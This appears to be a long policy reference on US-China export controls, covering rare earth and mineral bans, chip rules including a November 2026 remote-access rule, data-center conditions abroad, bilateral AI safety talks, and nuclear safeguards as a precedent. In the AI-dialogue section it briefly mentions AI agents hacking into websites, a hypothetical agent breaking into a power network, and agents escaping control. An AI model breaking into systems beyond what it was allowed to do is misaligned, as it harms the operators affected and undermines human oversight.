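In September 2025 the US extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them. The largest escalation came in October, when China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Chinese officials would also review case by case any sale for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

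The market shares below for gallium, graphite and antimony are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The rare earth figure comes from Graylin and Rosenwasser.

| Material | China's share | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99 percent of primary low-purity output | Ban on exports to the US, December 2024 | Ban suspended until January 27, 2027 |
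| Germanium | Largest producer; no share given | Ban on exports to the US, December 2024 | Ban suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Antimony | 36 percent of mined output | Ban on exports to the US, December 2024 | Ban suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Natural graphite | About 80 percent of output | Stricter review of exports to the US, December 2024 | Stricter review suspended until January 27, 2027 |
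| Rare earths | About 90 percent of refining | Licenses for seven elements, April 2025; wider controls, October 2025 | October controls suspended until January 10, 2027 |

A cutoff does more harm when the supplier has a high market share, but the effect also depends on how quickly other producers can expand. American buyers of antimony can turn to mines outside China, which produce the other 64 percent, though they will have to outbid those mines' existing customers. Almost nobody outside China makes primary gallium, so a buyer facing a cutoff has to use up its stocks, recycle or wait for someone to build a new plant.

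### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rare earth controls for a year and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, 2026. The US suspended the subsidiaries rule and its new port fees on Chinese ships, and halved a 20 percent tariff that it had justified by China's role in the fentanyl trade.

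The truce did not suspend the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Trump announced the H200 sales less than six weeks later, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington and Beijing had negotiated the licensing arrangement. Pressure over minerals may have contributed to the arrangement, as may the 25 percent payment and Nvidia's long campaign for access to the Chinese market.

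China's mineral controls fit the conditions for successful pressure better than US chip controls do. China objected to a specific rule that the US could suspend without giving up much, and China could check for itself whether the US had done so. The US needed the minerals and could not quickly replace them. But the two sides settled tariffs, port fees and export controls together, so it is impossible to say how much each threat contributed.

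China also kept much of its leverage. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that exporters still need licenses for the minerals and that the ban on sales to US military users remains in force. The license requirement of April 2025 also stayed in place. Officials can slow licensing without announcing it, so a promise to restore supplies is hard to check. Washington says Beijing has not kept its promise to ease rare earth supplies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

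In September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, the two leaders extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027.

### The November 2026 rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centers in other countries (see "Conditions on chip sales to third countries, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026"). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

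The rule took effect on November 19, the day the leaders met. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's published summary of the talks, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said the two sides should prevent escalation and manage differences they could not yet resolve. Before the trip, Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." After the trip, Bessent said no further restrictions on chip sales to China were needed.

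On November 24, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to expire on November 27, to January 27. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the ban return, without announcing anything new. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule, and that Xi may want stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American chip measure goes further. A ban that China can restore at any time may be more useful to it than one already in force, which would push American buyers to find other suppliers.

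Both sides have kept adding other measures. The US announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. On November 30 China announced license requirements for exports of advanced humanoid robots, starting on December 29. Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of all humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) presents the license requirements as a response to July US restrictions on foreign robots, so they were probably not the threatened response to the chip rule.

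On the same day, US agencies warned companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards. If China enforces the regulations, a multinational could face a penalty in one country for obeying the other's laws, and American threats against foreign suppliers would be less effective.

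Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Congress could raise tensions by passing the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing and that it would be willing to retaliate.

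### Effects on China's computing power, chips and models

The controls have made it harder for China to obtain computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had tracked, and China about 15 percent. The controls can't account for the whole gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centers, and Chinese companies may have hidden some of their machines.

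Many Chinese developers have worked around the controls by using data centers abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. If the US closed both routes completely and China replaced none of the loss, China would have about 40 percent less advanced compute than forecast. Complete enforcement is unlikely, so the real loss should be smaller.

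China's chip production has grown, but there is little evidence of how much it produces. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which showed that a Chinese foundry could make such chips without the best lithography machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His agency had an interest in giving a low figure, and output has probably risen since then, but the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have been three times his number. China's government left those chips in a warehouse, so it is either confident in its own chip industry or willing to sacrifice a lot to build one.

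Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models vary. In September 2026 Trump said that the US led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". At the start of that year, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

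The OpenRouter figure measures popularity among one service's customers, many of whom may be looking for a cheap model, so it doesn't show that Chinese models are equally capable. The seven-month estimate is better evidence on capability, but Chinese models could be close behind even if their developers have much less compute. Chinese developers have made their training more efficient, and some may have trained their models on American models' answers, a method called distillation. Compute also limits how many people a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, which a comparison of each country's best model doesn't measure.

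### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient AI industry, eroding the lead they were meant to preserve. BIS's own account supports part of this argument. The agency wrote in December 2024 that China had responded to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment by funding research, building alternative factories and supporting domestic toolmakers.

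BIS would reply that China was already trying to do all this. Its leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, and the state was spending heavily on one well before October 2022. The controls may therefore have sped up substitution without causing it. They make Chinese chipmakers more eager to expand but also deny them the machines they need to do so.

Nobody can observe how China's industry would have developed without the controls, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Without controls, a country would buy 100 units of compute a year. With them, it makes 30 units in the first year and increases its output by 50 percent a year, to 45 in the second year and 68 in the third. Over those three years it has 143 units instead of 300. In the fourth year it makes 101 units, and from then on it no longer needs the imports.

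The sender has gained a great deal if the next three years of AI development matter most, but if the competition lasts for decades, it has given up a market and a source of influence for a temporary advantage. A sender that wants to bargain over standards does worse still, because its threat becomes worthless as s, the share the target can replace, approaches 1. In this example, the sender should propose a bargain in the first year or two.

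Selling older chips to China is one way to slow its switch to domestic ones. Jensen Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Beijing's import limits suggest that Chinese officials also think American sales slow the switch, and are limiting imports to speed it up. The pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic chips now comes partly from their own government, so lifting the American controls might no longer relieve it.

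The same argument applies to China's controls on minerals. Each time Beijing cuts off supplies, American officials have a stronger case for paying more to mine and refine the minerals elsewhere. They have already urged other major economies to reduce their dependence on China.

### What the pressure has produced on AI safety

The United States has not used any of its chip rules to ask China to test its models for dangerous capabilities, accept inspections or regulate its developers in any particular way. Since 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services before launch, but it did not adopt this requirement in response to any American offer. Stricter Chinese safety rules would not make a Chinese company more likely to get a license.

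The US has not tied access to its own market to safety either. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). These companies cannot change their nationality, but a rule that admitted any model that passed an independent test would have given them a reason to have their models tested.

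The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI. Their officials discussed its risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's announcement refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)), while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

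The channel could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. But the governments have not published a definition of an "incident" or said who would answer a call, as the investor Stephen Wu noted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel also relies entirely on each government to report its own incidents. Nothing public obliges either side to do so, and neither can check what the other says.

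Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi received no chips in return for that agreement, which came about two weeks before the US tightened its chip controls.

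The next round of the dialogue was set for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no outcome had been widely reported by early December. In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreed requirements would be a development standard in the sense used here, and both countries already have some form of pre-release review to build on.

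There is little sign that chip pressure led to the talks. Washington did not publicly offer chips in exchange for talks or threaten a cutoff if Beijing stayed away. Both governments have their own reasons to fear hacking, biological weapons and AI agents that escape control. The pressure may have made talks harder. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing could see the administration fighting over export policy and did not know whom to deal with.

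Trump has also ruled out much of what a bargain would require. In September he said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was not looking to open its AI work to China while it was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. If the US will not accept a common standard for its own developers, it has little to propose to China. The trade dispute could also disrupt the talks, because they are part of the trade consultations and the truce expires on January 10.

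## Conditions on chip sales to third countries, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

US chip controls on China also depend on third countries, which buy, host and sometimes resell the same chips. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best processors may be able to rent them from a data center in Malaysia, and a dishonest buyer in Singapore can ship them on to Shenzhen. In January 2025, President Biden issued a single rule for nearly the whole world, the AI Diffusion Rule. President Trump dropped that rule, made separate deals with a few governments, and in November 2026 put new conditions on data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

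### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared five days before Biden left office. It required a license for exports of advanced chips to every country, then relaxed the requirement according to the destination. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo still could not buy them. Most other countries could buy a limited quantity.

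For each country in that middle group, the limit was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Biden White House said a government could double its limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient (about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s), Export Compliance Daily reported.

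Companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users", data center operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get approval to build in much of the world, provided it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company based elsewhere could get approval for one country at a time. According to BIS guidance, such a company would get its own allocation, and its chips would no longer count against its host country's.

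In return, operators had to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and staff screening. These were meant to stop people from stealing or diverting chips and models, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes them as "safety and security mitigations". An approved operator did not have to test whether a customer's model was dangerous.

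The rule also controlled the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a license to store such weights in most countries. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold but requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, while the federal control dealt with where the weights could go and how well their holders protected them.

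### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The second objection had some merit. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group, and a government that had never allowed chips to be diverted faced the same basic limit as one that had. But because the rule never operated, nobody knows how many governments would have tightened their export controls to get a larger allocation.

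Dropping the rule also caused confusion about an older one. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so companies asked whether it still applied. On May 31, 2026, more than a year after shelving the Diffusion Rule, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

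### The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates

Trump was touring the Gulf the week BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule, and he and the Emirati president announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The Emirates wanted chips for a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to align their national security regulations with American ones, including protections against diversion. They also agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large as those they built at home.

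In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, an Emirati AI company. It approved the same number for Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule that lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the whole country now qualifies for more exceptions to US licensing, but only parties that BIS has named can receive the chips license-free. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) attributes the change partly to the Emirates' commitment to implement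 export controls on sensitive American technology.

Exporters do much of the monitoring. Conventus Law (2026) advises them to confirm that BIS has approved every end user for the authorization they are using, and to continue their usual checks on the parties and the end use. BIS would need inspections, reports from the data center or the location checks described earlier to establish where a chip is a year later. The two governments have published little about how they check sites in the Emirates.

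This is the closest any chip deal has come so far to the conditional bargain described at the start. The Emirates took on export control obligations and got better access to chips. But they are also an American defense partner with a great deal of money to invest, so the deal is weak evidence about whether a poorer country could get similar terms by promising good controls alone.

### Rented chips and smuggled chips

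Moving restricted chips into China without a license is illegal, but renting them to a Chinese company was usually legal before November 2026 because export law covered shipments and rented chips did not move.

Renting appears to give China more computing power than smuggling does. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Estimates of both renting and smuggling are uncertain because rental contracts are private and smugglers hide their sales.

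Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, these companies either rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones. His post is weak evidence by itself, and Singh reports no confirmation from the companies.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how hard it can be to distinguish renting out chips from diverting them to China. The Singapore company ran data centers in Malaysia, served Chinese customers and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Renting out those chips could have been lawful, but investigators are trying to establish whether some of them went to China. Megaspeed denies that any did.

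The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. Commerce agents and Singapore police made on-site checks and interviewed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, before the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether chips or servers that passed through Malaysia went on to undeclared destinations. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

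BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, at least about two years after the investigation began. Building a sound case takes time, but companies have less reason to obey export controls if they expect to keep operating for two years after officials first suspect them.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

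An exporter of advanced chips must first find out whom the receiving data center serves, wherever that data center is. The exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other listed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. A company has the nationality of its ultimate parent, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese.

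Only the computing power that goes to these companies counts toward the threshold. Sites that operate as a single pool count as one data center, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster among three linked buildings. Indirect use also counts, so if a Japanese company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the exporter has to include those chips.

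Law firms describe the count in slightly different ways. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds up access across all covered companies, while Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s in one data center, their total would be above the threshold on WilmerHale's reading, but each customer would be far below it on Katten's.

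The exporter then has to ask how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. The exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, so it gains nothing by not asking. The presumption works well when a data center doesn't answer but less well when it lies, since the data center can name a customer whose real owner is hidden behind several companies.

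The exporter must tell the buyer that the buyer will need BIS's permission if it later starts serving companies from listed countries above the threshold. BIS treats such a change as a new transfer of the chips, even if the current operator played no part in importing them. Data centers that were already serving these companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS reviews applications under this part of the rule case by case.

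The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could rent 1,000 H100s to recommend shoes but would need a license to run a chatbot on them. Katten warns that the rule's introductory text seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a license for these systems too after 90 days.

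### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

To convert this into a training run, divide the chip's TPP by 16 to get its speed on 16-bit numbers, about 990 trillion operations per second. If all 758 chips run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), they perform

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

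That is about one forty-third of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53. A customer with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold and about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The US therefore requires a license for far less computing power than a developer would need to train a model that SB 53 covers.

A customer with 758 chips could still carry out a serious project. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The customer's chips would accumulate that many hours in about five months.

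WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large, but the two figures measure different things. The exemption limited how many chips a recipient could buy in a year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power a data center can provide to certain customers at any one time.

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centers. It could use the chips for separate experiments or to answer users' questions. To train one large model on all of them, it would have to connect the sites, which BIS could then treat as linked.

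### Licenses for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Emirates

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and can add others. It will review applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.

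If the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, the exporter needs no license under this part of the rule but must send BIS a monthly report. The report lists the buyer's parent company, the destination, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips. Over time, BIS could use these reports to build part of the chip register it lacks. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, although the American companies still need a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

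The July rule had moved the Emirates to a group of favored countries that this kind of license requirement normally exempts. The November rule therefore names the Emirates separately, so that buyers there without prior approval still need a license. Their applications get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a more favorable standard than the case-by-case review that Malaysian buyers face.

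The rule also affects Israel, which is not among the named destinations. Chip factories now need a license to deliver certain advanced chips to designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. Holland & Knight says a company headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threat to restrict imports greatly increases the possible pressure, because a country that could replace American chips with Chinese ones would still lose sales of furniture or electronics in the United States. But import restrictions would also hurt American importers and companies that have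 nothing to do with AI, so the United States might hesitate to impose them over a few thousand missing chips.

### Doubts about the law and about enforcement

As in the Anthropic case, BIS is regulating remote use, though it had long advised that remote use was not in itself an export. BIS had supported the House's remote access bill, but the bill has not become law, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

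The rule's defenders can argue that it regulates what happens to American chips, which BIS has always had the power to do. This argument is strongest when an exporter is about to ship new chips, and weaker when the chips are already abroad and the only change is that a new customer starts using them remotely. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses are supposed to lift.

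BIS will also have trouble checking whether data centers comply. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia as of 2025. BIS may have added officers since then, but it can't visit every data center that buys a thousand chips. The rule instead makes exporters question data centers and data centers question their customers, though each loses business if it asks too many questions.

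The threat of losing chips is weakest against the data center operators that worry Washington most, those that earn a large share of their revenue from Chinese customers BIS will not let them serve. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator earns 100, of which 30 comes from such customers. If it obeys, it loses 30. If it keeps those customers and BIS catches it and cuts off its chips, it eventually loses all 100. It should therefore obey if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 30 percent. If 80 of the 100 came from those customers, it should obey only if it thinks that chance is above 80 percent.

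The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The limits could, for example, send Chinese customers to data centers that use Huawei's chips, but that would take time because Huawei can't yet supply enough chips even for China. Chinese companies tried to reserve overseas capacity before the rule arrived, which suggests that they expected it to hurt them.

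### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia began tightening its own controls before the November rule. In July 2025, soon after reports that Washington was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian government started requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through the country.

In the week before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. The Korean news site iNews24, citing Reuters, reported that the government was also considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips.

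Officials could compare the two disclosures. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 busy chips need 14 megawatts. A data center that has imported 10,000 chips but uses only 7 megawatts has left many of them idle or no longer has them, and an inspector should find out which. But the figures would not show who is renting the chips, which is the main concern of the American rule.

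The timing suggests that American pressure influenced Malaysia, though Malaysia has other reasons to act. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and the government was already investigating whether companies had made false declarations about chips passing through its ports. Better controls could also help Malaysian buyers get licenses, since BIS considers a country's controls when it reviews applications.

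Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that American restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia. He expected Malaysia to suffer most. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore said it was studying the details, and wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. Governments have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, and BIS may change it in response.

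### Whether host countries have had to adopt AI development standards

None of the published conditions requires a host country to adopt an AI development standard. The United States has asked other governments to prevent diversion and strengthen their export controls, and it has asked data centers to protect their chips and identify their customers.

| Measure | What the US asks of the host government | What it asks of data centers or buyers | Required safety tests for AI models |
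|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Closer alignment on export controls and technology security, for a larger allocation | Security measures, for approved status | None |
| Emirati arrangement | Protection against diversion and implementation of export controls | Prior approval, for license-free chips | None published |
| November 2026 rule | Effective export controls and cooperation with BIS, which count in license reviews | Customer checks, and a license to serve listed countries above 12 million TPP | None |

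The Diffusion Rule came closest, because its protections for model weights were rules on how companies secure AI systems, which is one part of what this reference calls a development standard. But these rules applied to companies, and a host government did not have to write them into its own law.

When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, it said a binding agreement, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments, committed the companies to secure, trusted and responsible AI development. The agreement governs the two companies' work together and does not bind other developers in the Emirates.

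Under the November rule, a Malaysian data center that identifies every customer and turns away Chinese companies could rent 50,000 chips to a developer that does no testing, while a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices would need a license to rent 1,000.

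## Nuclear exports and the demand for international inspections

A 1978 US law allows a country outside the five recognized nuclear powers to buy American reactors and fuel only if it lets international inspectors check all its nuclear material. Most other suppliers have followed guidelines with the same requirement since 1992. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programs when they risked losing American supply and protection. India refused the inspections for three decades and eventually won an exemption. The United States has not similarly made chip sales depend on how a foreign government regulates AI development.

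### How inspectors use a country's own accounts

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains only a few percent uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium enriched well beyond that or plutonium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out. A country with enrichment or reprocessing plants can use them to make civilian fuel or material for weapons.

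The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control.

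The accounts start with the company or laboratory that handles the material. Each state has to run a national accounting system and report to the agency, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. The authorities divide nuclear sites into zones called material balance areas, and the operator measures whatever enters or leaves each one. At the end of an accounting period, the operator takes stock and calculates

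material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause could be measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft.

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and both with what they find at the site. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count items such as fuel assemblies and containers of powder, and measure some of their properties. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA takes the quality of the national system into account but still makes its own measurements.

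The agency's goals specify an amount of nuclear material and a deadline for detecting its loss. The amount, called a "significant quantity", is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a state would need for one bomb. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

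Accounting works best for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. Plutonium in solution has to be measured. If a hypothetical reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can count chips in a data center much as they count fuel assemblies, so this should be the easy part of an AI inspection.

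### How suppliers made inspections a condition of sale

The NPT lets its members export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only if safeguards cover the exported items and the material made with them. A buyer outside the treaty could therefore admit inspectors to an imported reactor while running another that nobody inspected.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made exports conditional on safeguards at all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*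 (2017) describes this condition, usually called "full-scope safeguards". Existing customers had about two years to comply. The president could waive the condition, but Congress could overrule him.

The act also helped buyers meet the standard. It authorized courses on how to set up a national accounting system, and the US Department of Energy ran them with the IAEA, according to the department's *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes*. This kind of training lowers the cost of complying, which is the left side of the earlier inequality.

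The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings that seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, had begun holding in London in 1975. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, listed goods that members should sell only under safeguards, but did not require the buyer to open its other facilities to inspection. For the next 14 years, a buyer that rejected American terms could look for a more lenient supplier.

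The group adopted the full-scope condition in 1992. By then Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had agreed to full-scope safeguards, and few countries with significant nuclear programs still refused. The rule therefore consolidated a standard most buyers had already accepted. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

Countries that want nuclear power have few suppliers to choose from outside the group. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programs in 2017 but only 12 that made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the group, as did all five countries whose companies build most of the world's reactors.

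### Automatic penalties

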